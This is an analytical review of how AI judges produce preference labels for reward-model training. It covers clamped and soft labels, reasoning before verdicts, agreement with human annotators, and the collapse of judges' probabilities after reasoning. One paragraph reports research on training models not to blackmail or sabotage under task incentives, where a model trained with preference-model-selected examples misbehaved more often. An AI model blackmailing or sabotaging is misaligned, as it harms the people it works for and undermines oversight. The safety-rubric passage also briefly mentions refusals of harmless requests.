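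Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so smoothing hard labels to 0.6 and 0.4 gives the same average loss as randomly reversing 40% of them. Clamping to 40–60% therefore amounts to assuming that the judge picks the right response 60% of the time, however easy or hard the comparison.

Whether that assumption improves the labels depends on the judge's real accuracy. Under the Brier score, the label closer to that accuracy is better, so 0.6 beats 0.8 only if the judge is right less than 70% of the time, and beats 0.98 only if it is right less than 79% of the time. If the judge was right in 85% of the training comparisons, clamping at 0.6 made the labels worse as probabilities, and the better behavior must have come from something else, such as the weaker reward. If it was right in only 60%, clamping also corrected its average confidence. Bai and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy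 on the training comparisons, so the published results don't show whether clamping made the labels more accurate.

### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison between clamping ranges is qualitative. Bai and colleagues list clamping among strategies that seemed to give more diverse and higher-quality responses, but their crowdworker results do not include separate scores for assistants trained on unclamped or 20–80% labels. They also do not report a range narrower than 40–60%. Results improved each time they narrowed the range, but the trend must reverse at some point, because at 50–50 every label is the same and the reward model learns nothing from the AI comparisons.

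The effect of reasoning on the finished assistant is also hard to isolate. The version with reasoning used a different judge, prompt format and examples, and its labels were clamped instead of soft. The slight gain in harmlessness and slight loss in helpfulness could come from any of these changes. Separating them would require training on direct verdicts from the RLHF judge, and also on clamped labels from the pretrained one. Bai and colleagues compared the accuracy of pretrained and RLHF models, but their training runs without reasoning used only pretrained judges.

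The change of judge also makes the collapse harder to explain. RLHF can alter how a model distributes its probabilities, so the new judge might have been more confident even without a rationale. The researchers attributed the collapse to the rationales naming the winner, and the masking experiment by Welch and colleagues supports that mechanism, though for questions about images. This mechanism probably accounts for most of the effect, but without the RLHF judge's direct probabilities, nobody can tell how much more confident that judge already was.

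The 2022 paper's only calibration plot covers a 52-billion-parameter judge's labels on the 438 test questions. It almost certainly shows direct verdicts, made without reasoning first. The caption does not mention reasoning, which Bai and colleagues usually mark explicitly elsewhere, and they describe the plotted probabilities as reasonably well calibrated, the opposite of what they report for probabilities after a rationale. They do not plot calibration for the reasoned or clamped labels, so readers can't check how badly calibrated the reasoned probabilities were or how much clamping helped.

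Even for direct verdicts, the plot covers only questions that the researchers wrote so that one answer was better. A judge could be well calibrated on those questions and still be overconfident when comparing two similar responses from the same model.

### What Anthropic did afterwards

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues asked whether a broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. They trained three assistants of 175 billion parameters, each with its own reward model, and treated the AI labels differently every time:

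| Reward model | AI comparisons | Human helpfulness comparisons | Rationale first? | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for humanity | 97,706 | none | no | soft |
| Good for humanity, with helpfulness | 97,706 | 97,706 | no | hard |
| Constitutional AI baseline | 97,706 | 97,706 | yes | clamped to 40–60% |

They rounded the AI labels in the second row because the human labels they were mixing in were binary. In the baseline they mixed binary and clamped labels, as in 2022, to allow a direct comparison with the earlier work. They used the 40–60% range because it had worked in the original experiment, and they did not test it again.

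Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on hard labels about as helpful as the baseline and nearly as harmless. This is a little surprising given the 2022 finding that hard labels did much worse than soft ones. The assistant trained on soft labels became steadily less helpful and, after about 250 training steps, somewhat evasive. Kundu and colleagues suspected that a lack of helpfulness data caused this, which is more plausible than blaming the soft labels. The experiment shows that hard labels can produce a good assistant when the other half of the data rewards helpfulness. It does not show which kind of label is best, because the baseline also differed from the other two assistants in its principles and prompts.

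Kundu and colleagues also suggested averaging the judge's probabilities over all the principles for each comparison, instead of drawing one principle at random. If six of their nine broad principles favored response A and three favored B, the average probability for A would be about 0.67 even if every verdict were close to 0 or 1. They left this for future work because of the computation required. The average would measure how much the verdict depends on the principle, not how much it varies between rationales written under one principle.

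Anthropic has published less about how it makes preference labels now. When it announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said its approach had evolved significantly since 2023. Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses".

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic trained its models not to blackmail or sabotage when an assignment gives them an incentive to. They say the company still uses a preference model in RLHF. When they used its scores to select training examples, the resulting model misbehaved more often than when a prompted language model selected the examples. They believe the preference model in use at the time was not well calibrated about appropriate behavior in such situations, but they give no calibration measurements.

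Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how a ranking becomes a training label, and Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss it in their main text. Neither source makes clear whether the judge now reasons first or whether Anthropic still clamps the judge's probabilities.

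## Does reasoning first make the labels agree better with people?

Reasoning first usually makes the labels agree better with people, but the size of the gain depends on what the judge is comparing. Judges that reason first are much more accurate on mathematics and code, where they can work out which response is right. On helpfulness, harmlessness and legal questions, most published effects are small and some are negative.

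### Google's RLAIF experiments

Bai and colleagues had tested reasoning on questions written so that one answer was better. Lee and colleagues tested it on ordinary human preference data, which included comparisons of Reddit summaries and of chatbot responses that people had judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. They used PaLM 2 Large as the judge, with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. The basic prompt only asked which response was better. The detailed prompt resembled the instructions that human annotators receive, and for summaries it defined each criterion of quality.

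These are the percentages of pairs on which the judge agreed with people, first without reasoning and then with it:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1 → 77.5 | 67.8 → 69.1 | 69.4 → 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 → 78.0 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 70.1 → 70.1 |
| Detailed, one example | 76.2 → 77.4 | 67.6 → 67.4 | 71.5 → 69.9 |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3 → 76.8 | 67.3 → 67.4 | 71.6 → 69.2 |

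Reasoning raised agreement on summaries with every prompt. On helpfulness, it raised agreement by 1.3 points with the basic prompt and made almost no difference with the detailed ones. On harmlessness, it lowered agreement by 1.6 and 2.4 points when the prompt contained solved examples. The best harmlessness prompt reached 72.1% agreement using the basic instructions and two examples, without reasoning.

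The benefits of detailed instructions and reasoning seem to overlap. On summaries, the instructions alone raised agreement with people by 1.3 points and reasoning alone raised it by 1.4, but together they raised it by only 1.9. Both may lead the judge to account for the same things, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point. The judge's size mattered much more than either. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78.0% of summaries, PaLM 2 Small on 73.8%, and PaLM 2 Extra Small on 62.7%.

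Many of the differences in the table are within sampling error. With 3,500 pairs, an agreement rate of 70–76% has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Comparing two prompts on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs where one prompt is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Lee and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed, but if 350 did (10%), a gain of 1.4 points would mean that reasoning corrected about 200 and spoiled about 150. The standard error of that difference is √350, or about 19 verdicts, so the gain of 49 verdicts would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. If 20% of the verdicts had changed, the gain would be 1.9 standard errors from zero. On the same assumptions, the gain of 0.6 points with the detailed prompt is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

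The summary pairs were also easier than average, because the researchers kept only those on which the human annotator had expressed high confidence. Their results therefore can't show whether reasoning helps when two summaries are close in quality. The selection also makes the judge's 78% look slightly better against the 73–77% agreement among people, because that range is an estimate for the whole dataset, not just its clearest pairs.

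### Did the better labels produce a better policy?

Labels made with the basic prompt and no reasoning agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs, while labels made with the detailed prompt and reasoning agreed on 78.0%. Lee and colleagues trained a summarization policy on each set of labels, and human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time.

Part of this advantage came from length. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary wins from the ratio of their lengths. When they used it to estimate the result for summaries of equal length, the 59% fell to 55%. Both policies still beat the supervised model they started from, with length-corrected win rates of 63% and 59%.

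The reward model trained on reasoned labels, however, was less accurate on held-out human preferences than the one trained on direct labels (74.2% versus 77.9%). Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not accurately reflect how useful it is for training.

The collapse may be one reason. If the reasoned labels were closer to 0 and 1, training on them would have given the reward model larger score gaps, and so given the policy a stronger training signal. That could have improved the summaries even though the reward model ranked more pairs wrongly. Lee and colleagues do not report the spread of the labels or the reward gaps, so this is a guess.

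The experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two prompts also gave different instructions. Labels from the detailed prompt without reasoning agreed with people on 77.4% of pairs, only 0.6 points less than with reasoning, and training a third policy on those labels would have provided the missing comparison. The researchers also compared only one policy of each kind. They chose the final version of each from four candidates, using a language model's verdicts and their own reading of about a dozen examples, so the result depends partly on luck.

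The main experiments used the prompt whose labels had agreed best with people's on each task, so the judge reasoned before labeling for summaries and helpfulness but not for harmlessness. Only the harmlessness policy beat its counterpart trained on human labels, with evaluators rating 88% of its responses harmless, against 76%. On the other two tasks, the AI-trained and human-trained policies did about equally well. The tasks are too different to attribute the harmlessness result to the lack of reasoning, but reasoning clearly wasn't necessary for good results.

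### Paired tests on newer judges

Some newer open-weight models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can switch a long stretch of thinking on or off without changing the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Is Not Free* with three sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. They used their own version of three benchmarks for judges (JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2), with 5,368 pairs in total.

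| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens used with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times as many |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times as many |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times as many |

These gains of 4.5 to 8.3 points are several times larger than those at Google, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared a long rationale with a short one, since their prompt still asked the judge for a short explanation before its verdict when thinking was off, whereas Lee and colleagues compared a short rationale with none. The judge can already name the winner in a short explanation, so switching thinking off in this way might lower the cost of a label without preventing the collapse.

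The two studies also measure accuracy against different kinds of label. Lee and colleagues' labels record which response an annotator preferred. Many labels in the newer benchmarks record which response is correct, for example which of two versions of a program has no bug. A higher score on these labels shows that the judge picks the correct response more often, but it shows agreement with people only to the extent that they would have picked it too.

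Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, broke the results on RewardBench down by category. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and showed every pair in both orders. Accuracy changed as follows when they switched thinking on:

| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Errors removed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 | 20% |
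| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 47% |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 22% |
| Mathematics and code | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 83% |

The last column gives the share of the 4B judge's errors that thinking removed. This is a fairer comparison than the change in points, because a judge that starts at 95% can't gain more than 5 points. Mathematics and code show by far the largest gains on this measure too.

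Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. Jayarao and colleagues also ran the judge three times without thinking and combined its verdicts. This tripled the computation but raised the 4B judge's accuracy on mathematics and code by only 0.7 points, while thinking raised it by 19. Thinking took 2.5 times as much computation as a single direct verdict in that category and about 1.5 times as much in Chat. These ratios are lower than Zhang and colleagues' because they include all the arithmetic the model performs, including reading a long prompt, not just the tokens it uses.

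Some of the gain came from judges becoming less sensitive to the order of the responses. On a sample of RewardBench, the 4B judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 76% of mathematics and code pairs without thinking and for 96% with it. A judge whose verdict changes with the order is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. After accounting for those pairs, a rough estimate is that the judge was wrong in both orders on about 11% of pairs without thinking and about 2% with it. Thinking therefore also corrected many mistakes that did not depend on order.

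Reasoning also made some verdicts worse. In Chat Hard, the thinking judge was right and the direct judge wrong on 22.5% of the items, while the reverse was true on 4.0%. In ordinary Chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so the thinking judge got about two verdicts wrong that the direct judge had right for every three it corrected.

### What makes a comparison gain?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a comparison requires explicit verification. They found the largest gains for the extra computation in mathematics and coding, and small or negative changes in safety and knowledge. In one of their examples, two responses calculate how many factors of 7 a product contains, and one of them undercounts the contribution of 49. The judge without thinking preferred the wrong response because its explanation was more detailed, while the thinking judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and chose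 correctly.

Some comparisons are checkable, meaning that the judge can work out which response is better, for example by repeating a calculation, tracing a program or comparing a response with an instruction. Others are matters of taste, such as a choice between two pleasant condolence messages, where reasoning can't produce an answer that everyone must accept. Most real comparisons involve both. A judge can check whether a summary contains a false statement, for example, but readers may still disagree about whether they like its tone.

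Chat Hard fits this account better than you might expect from its name. Most of its pairs come from LLMBar, where one response follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't, though it often looks more polished. The judge can check both responses against the instruction, and the 4B judge made about half as many errors when it reasoned first.

The smallest judge, a 0.6B model, followed this pattern less closely. With thinking on, it gained 19 points in ordinary Chat, as much as in mathematics and code, but only 2 in Chat Hard. It apparently needed to think about comparisons that the 4B model could judge immediately, and could not solve the harder ones even with thinking. Whether a comparison is checkable therefore depends partly on the judge. The 4B model's small gain in Chat is also weak evidence about whether thinking helps with matters of taste, because that model was already right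 95% of the time and had little room to improve.

### When the judge can't do the check

Even when a comparison has a right answer, a judge that reasons first may not find it. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, to think through two responses before scoring them, then had people check 500 pairs from each of the main categories. The judge was right on 78% of open questions but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. It tended to reward detail and style over correctness.

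Li and colleagues then gave the judge the standard answers. It first checked whether each response reached the correct answer, and compared the quality of the reasoning only when both did. Accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. The experiment shows that asking a weak judge to reason did not make it reliable on questions with checkable answers, but it does not measure what reasoning contributed, because they did not test the judge without reasoning.

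Law provides a test with much stronger judges. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, assembled 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal questions, with tasks that range from recalling a statute to drafting an indictment. A rubric or a fixed rule produced the preferences, and a human annotator confirmed each one. The researchers tested five judges with thinking on and off, showing each pair in both orders:

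| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | -0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | +1.7 |

The average change is 0.6 points. If thinking changed whether the verdict was right on 10% of the pairs, each measured change would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so only the last stands out from the noise, and only slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually improves performance. Four of the five results fit that conclusion, but the improvement is too small to matter for most purposes.

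The same models gained more from thinking in other experiments, so the judges' strength does not explain the small gains on legal questions. Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's average over the four RewardBench categories by 10.5 points and its accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' general benchmarks by 4.5 points, but its accuracy on legal questions by only 1.7 points. Qwen3-8B gained 5.7 points on the general benchmarks and lost 0.9 points on legal questions. The prompts also differed, but the questions probably account for most of such a large contrast.

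Legal questions are not matters of taste either, and Huang and colleagues chose tasks with relatively clear criteria. When they gave the judges a reference answer, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.9% to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%. Those gains are 7 and 10 times as large as the same judges' gains from thinking. A judge that hasn't learned what a statute says usually can't work it out from the two responses, but it can check a sum using only the prompt and its general skills.

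The results for separate legal tasks support this only in part. Tasks that test legal knowledge were the only group in which all five judges improved with thinking, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, so thinking may help a judge recall legal knowledge. On tasks that require extracting information, three of the five did worse with thinking. These groups contain only 306 and 228 pairs, so some of the changes must be noise.

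The same distinction helps explain Zhang and colleagues' weak results for knowledge questions, which come from university-level examinations and do have right answers. In one medical example, about which tuning fork to use for testing vibration sense, the non-thinking judge chose the correct response. The thinking judge brought up side issues, such as whether to test the dominant arm, and chose the wrong one.

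In safety comparisons, the judge may lack a standard rather than a fact, because whether a refusal is better than a cautious answer depends on the policy the developer wants. Jayarao and colleagues wrote rubrics that stated the policy, for example by defining a proper refusal and penalizing refusals of harmless requests. With a rubric and no thinking, the 4B judge scored 95.3% on safety, compared with 91.7% with seven solved examples and 87.7% with thinking but no rubric. Lee and colleagues also found that examples worked better than reasoning for judging harmlessness, using a different model and different data. A judge that reasons without such guidance may arrive at its own standard of harm instead of the annotators'.

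### When the judge already has the answer

If reasoning helps a judge by letting it work out the right answer, it should help little when the prompt already contains that answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with single responses instead of pairs. Small judges saw a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and said whether the solution was correct. They answered either in at most 10 tokens or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Thirteen judges did both, and made 64,824 judgments in each mode.

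Quick verdicts were more accurate on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges. On general questions, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to, reasoning was better for 8 of the 13. At first sight this reverses the pattern in the paired comparisons. Accuracy on two of the eight datasets shows what happened, with the quick verdict first and the reasoned one second:

| Judge | GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | WinoGrande (pronouns) |
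|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7 → 91.6 | 71.4 → 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5 → 90.0 | 93.8 → 94.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2 → 91.6 | 93.2 → 94.7 |
| Phi-4 (14B, Microsoft) | 97.0 → 90.3 | 93.9 → 92.7 |

When the prompt includes the reference answer, judging a mathematics solution only requires comparing two numbers, so reasoning can add little. It can also lower measured accuracy. The prompt for quick verdicts told judges to look only at the final answer, and the program that scored the verdicts also checked only the final answer. A judge that read the whole solution might have rejected a correct answer because of a faulty step, which would count as an error. Some of the apparent loss could therefore come from judges applying a stricter standard.

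The table gives reason to doubt Laddha and colleagues' view that the gains on general questions come from the difficulty of commonsense inference in ten tokens. Qwen3-4B gained 23 points on pronouns, but the larger judges were already at about 93% without reasoning and changed by less than two points. The judges also had the reference answer, so they did not need to solve the question themselves. The large gain looks more like a weakness in Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts on that dataset than a general benefit of reasoning about common sense.

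### Matters of taste

Smaller gains on questions of taste do not necessarily mean that reasoning improves fewer verdicts there. Suppose that a fraction q of people prefer the more popular response. A judge that chooses it will agree with a random annotator with probability q, and a judge that chooses the other response with probability 1 - q. Correcting the judge's choice therefore raises agreement by

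q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1

This is 1 if everyone agrees, 0.4 if people split 70/30, and 0.1 if they split 55/45. If reasoning corrected 5% of the verdicts in each case, measured agreement would rise by 5, 2 and 0.5 points. The small gains on Lee and colleagues' helpfulness data could therefore reflect a larger improvement in how often the judge picked the majority's choice. But disagreement among people can't turn a gain into a loss, so it doesn't explain why reasoning lowered agreement on harmlessness when the prompt contained examples.

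An experiment could separate these effects by switching reasoning on and off for pairs that many people had judged, and grouping the pairs by how evenly people split. None of these experiments did so. Lee and colleagues removed the less certain summaries, and Huang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in score. The effect of reasoning is therefore least known for the pairs most likely to divide people, where a soft label would carry the most information.

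Laddha and colleagues also asked judges to score 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and measured how well the scores ranked the summaries in the same order as human ratings. The correlation was 0.52 for Phi-4 and 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to think before it answers. On 80 conversations, where the scores were compared with those of two much larger language models instead of people, the correlation was 0.22 for Phi-4 and 0.57 for the reasoning version. The sample of conversations is small, and the two models differ in their training as well as in whether they think first. Still, the results suggest that a reasoning judge can agree more with other models without agreeing more with people, so agreement with a stronger model is a poor substitute for human labels on questions of taste.

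## What information is lost when the probabilities collapse?

Reasoning can help a judge pick the right response more often and still make its labels worse. Wang and colleagues ran four judges with and without reasoning and compared several ways of reading their verdicts. When GPT-4o ranked pairs of chatbot responses from the MT-Bench dataset, reasoning raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3% but also raised the squared error of its probabilities from 0.101 to 0.136. The labels no longer showed how strong each preference was, which matters most when two responses are close.

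### The most likely verdict and the mean

The judges were GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which is specialized for evaluation. The reasoning version of each prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict. The datasets were RewardBench, with 2,985 response pairs that each have one labeled winner, and MT-Bench, with 1,814 pairs of responses to two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Accuracy on MT-Bench covers only the 1,132 pairs on which the human verdicts unanimously favored one response.

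The judges either scored each response from 1 to 9 in its own prompt, scored both responses in one prompt, or named the better response. For each format, the researchers compared using the most likely verdict alone with using the mean of all possible verdicts, weighted by probability. The most likely verdict is a hard label, which *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes as a one-bit version of the probability that discards most of its ranking information.

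Suppose a judge scores two responses separately. It gives the first a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the second a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The means are 7.4 and 6.6, so the first response wins. Wang and colleagues turn this into a label by computing

expected difference / (expected absolute difference + standard deviation of the difference)

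and rescaling the result from the range -1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. Here the ratio is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.69) = 0.54, which becomes a label of 0.77.

If an explanation raises the probability of a 7 to 99% for both responses, the label falls to 0.56. If it instead raises the probability of an 8 for one response and a 7 for the other to 100%, the label is 1, even though the responses are one point apart on a nine-point scale. Collapse therefore pushes ranking labels towards 0 or 1, but it can also push scoring labels towards 0.5 and turn a slight preference into a tie.

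### How much the spread shrinks

Wang and colleagues measured the average standard deviation of each judge's verdicts, with the options rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell is without reasoning and the second is with it:

| Judge | Task | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | scoring separately | 0.103 → 0.039 | 0.116 → 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | scoring together | 0.066 → 0.042 | 0.064 → 0.038 |
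| GPT-4o | ranking | 0.065 → 0.002 | 0.114 → 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | scoring separately | 0.101 → 0.060 | 0.093 → 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | scoring together | 0.106 → 0.054 | 0.092 → 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ranking | 0.318 → 0.215 | 0.331 → 0.186 |

The spread shrank in every row, but by very different amounts. On RewardBench rankings, GPT-4o lost 97% of its spread and Llama lost 32%.

With two options, the standard deviation is √(p(1 - p)), so we can convert the ranking figures back into probabilities. If every pair had the same standard deviation, Llama's verdicts would go from about 89/11 without reasoning to 95/5 with it, and GPT-4o's from 99.6/0.4 to odds of about 250,000 to 1. GPT-4o therefore already gave one option nearly all the probability in most rankings before it wrote any explanation. The actual standard deviations vary from pair to pair, and a few uncertain verdicts probably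 account for much of the average.

Wang and colleagues do not explain why Llama kept more of its spread. Llama's explanations may have been less decisive, or its verdicts may have followed them less closely. The comparison between judges is also not exact, because the small judges often failed to produce the required format and so received a slightly different ranking prompt.

GPT-4o sometimes reversed a nearly certain verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. With reasoning, the swap changed its RewardBench judgments by an average of 0.086, and the average squared change was 0.083. These two numbers can be so close only if nearly every change was close to 0 or 1, since a change of 0.5 would add 0.5 to one total and 0.25 to the other. GPT-4o therefore switched from near-certainty in one response to near-certainty in the other on about 8% of pairs. Without reasoning,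 the average absolute change was about the same (0.087), but the average squared change was only 0.037, so many of the changes were partial.

Averaging over both orders gives those reversed pairs a label of about 0.5. If GPT-4o was also wrong in both orders on 7% of pairs, its accuracy would be about 89% and its squared error about 0.09, close to the reported 88.6% and 0.094. So after reasoning, nearly all its labels were close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

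### Slight preferences hide in the ties

The mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons, and ties explain most of its advantage in scoring. When both responses get the same most likely score, the judge earns half a point for accuracy. The mean can still pick a winner:

| Judge, scoring separately on RewardBench | Pairs tied on most likely score | Mean's accuracy on those pairs | Accuracy gained by breaking ties |
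|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 17% | 72% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 13% | 64% | 1.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without reasoning | 35% | 69% | 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 27% | 60% | 2.7 points |

The last column multiplies the share of ties by how far the mean's accuracy on them exceeds 50%. For GPT-4o without reasoning, the result is 3.7 points, almost all of the 4.0-point gap in overall accuracy between the mean (88.0%) and the most likely score (84.0%). The two methods were about equally accurate on the other pairs.

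Reasoning broke some of the ties, but the probabilities were less useful for breaking those that remained. The effect on GPT-4o was milder on MT-Bench. Its ties fell from 21% to 13% with reasoning, and the mean identified the winner in 62% of ties both with and without it.

Comparing responses by their most likely scores still produces ties on a finer scale. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o score from 1 to 99 without reasoning, its tie rate on RewardBench rose from 17% to 20%. Like people, it favored round numbers. In the MT-Bench runs with reasoning, a multiple of 5 received an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the number next to it.

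When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, averaging its probabilities can break the tie. Suppose it gives response A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.30 when A comes second. Counting only the most likely verdict in each order gives A and B one win each, but the average probability of 0.625 favors A. On MT-Bench with reasoning, using the mean instead of the most likely verdict raised Prometheus's accuracy from 51.5% to 75.4%. It raised GPT-4o's only from 86.3% to 87.3%, because reasoning had left almost no spread in its probabilities.

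### Was reasoning worth the loss?

These are the accuracies when the researchers used the mean, again without reasoning first and then with it:

| Judge | Scoring separately, RewardBench | Scoring separately, MT-Bench | Scoring together, RewardBench | Scoring together, MT-Bench | Ranking, RewardBench | Ranking, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 → 87.4 | 83.2 → 83.6 | 87.6 → 87.1 | 86.8 → 86.3 | 90.5 → 88.6 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
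| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 → 72.7 | 81.5 → 78.7 | 76.8 → 72.1 | 81.2 → 82.3 | 68.6 → 74.2 | 76.5 → 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 → 63.8 | 74.0 → 62.6 | 71.0 → 68.1 | 80.4 → 80.0 | 59.1 → 63.9 | 65.5 → 73.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 → 64.6 | 81.6 → 72.1 | 70.8 → 70.5 | 80.9 → 78.3 | 48.8 → 69.7 | 33.4 → 75.4 |

The judges did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 scoring results, counting RewardBench's four categories separately. Most of that evidence comes from the small judges. GPT-4o did better without reasoning in six of its ten results, worse in three and the same in one, and the differences were usually less than a point.

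The separate scores on RewardBench are the best evidence that the lost spread was useful. Removing reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the researchers used the mean score, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most likely score. If the explanations had only led the judges to worse scores, they should have lowered accuracy about equally under both methods.

In ranking, reasoning helped every judge except GPT-4o on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses directly is harder than scoring them, so small judges gain more from an explanation than they lose from a narrower spread of probabilities. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar divide between weak and strong judges. On hard comparisons, removing the explanation made weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 and other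 top models stayed as consistent or improved.

Prometheus's 33.4% on MT-Bench needs another explanation, because random guessing would score 50%. The researchers got direct verdicts from the small judges by writing the start of the answer for them and reading the next token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Three Qwen3 judges did not naturally begin with a verdict on 12–49% of pairs. Forced verdicts on such pairs changed with the order of the responses 90% of the time, compared with 48% for verdicts taken after the judges had written their answers.

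Without reasoning, the probabilities can be widely spread simply because the judge has not yet reached a verdict, in which case the spread carries no information about the responses. This doesn't fully explain Prometheus's results, because a bias toward one position would cancel out over both orders of the responses and leave accuracy near 50%, whereas Prometheus consistently leaned toward the worse response.

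### What happened to the squared error

Squared error tests the label itself and not just the winner. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues computed it over all 1,814 pairs and used the average human verdict as the target, with a tie counting as 0.5. On RewardBench every target is 0 or 1, so the measure is the Brier score. Lower is better:

| Judge and task | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring separately | 0.102 → 0.099 | 0.097 → 0.115 |
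| GPT-4o, ranking | 0.077 → 0.094 | 0.101 → 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring separately | 0.155 → 0.198 | 0.104 → 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ranking | 0.214 → 0.187 | 0.135 → 0.126 |

Reasoning increased the error in five of the eight cases. It reduced Llama's ranking error on both datasets because it made the judge 4 to 6 points more accurate and preserved much of its spread. GPT-4o's scoring error hardly changed on RewardBench but rose by almost a fifth on MT-Bench. This would be expected if collapse does the most harm where the right label lies between 0 and 1, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

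A judge's probabilities are a weak guide to how people would split, even before reasoning narrows them, so the collapse loses less information about human disagreement than one might expect. On the 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human verdicts, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's rankings and the spread of the human verdicts was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. For Llama, the correlation was about zero in both cases. GPT-4o's full distribution was also only slightly closer to the distribution of human verdicts than its most likely ranking was.

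### How far these results carry

Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and did not optimize it. Each judge wrote one short explanation, always choosing the most probable next token. The judges date from 2024 or earlier and lack the long, trained reasoning of later models. Jayarao and colleagues found that such reasoning made Qwen3 judges more accurate on RewardBench, so the accuracy losses in scoring may not carry over to newer judges.

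The squared errors show that GPT-4o's ranking labels became worse as probabilities, but not how much this would harm a reward model, because no one trained a model on these labels. A reward model could recover some of the missing gradation by averaging over many similar pairs, as it can with hard labels.

### When is near-certainty right?

A probability close to 1 can be justified. If two responses give different answers to a sum and the judge can do the sum, it should be nearly certain which is better. Its confidence should match how often it gets such sums right. A judge that is right 95% of the time should report about 0.95, and it should report 0.9999 only if it makes one mistake in 10,000. GPT-4o's average spread after reasoning implied an error rate far below one in 10,000, but the model was wrong in both orders on about 7% of RewardBench pairs.

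When the label is a matter of taste, the information lost depends on what the probability refers to. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item on which annotators split 60/40. A model that is 100% confident in the majority's choice has no calibration error if the probability refers to what the majority chose, but 100% is far too high as an estimate of the share of annotators who chose it, which is 60%.

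Preference training needs an estimate of how people would split between two responses, because the reward model's loss treats a label as the probability that a person prefers one of them. If 60% of people would prefer the first response, the right label for it is 0.6.

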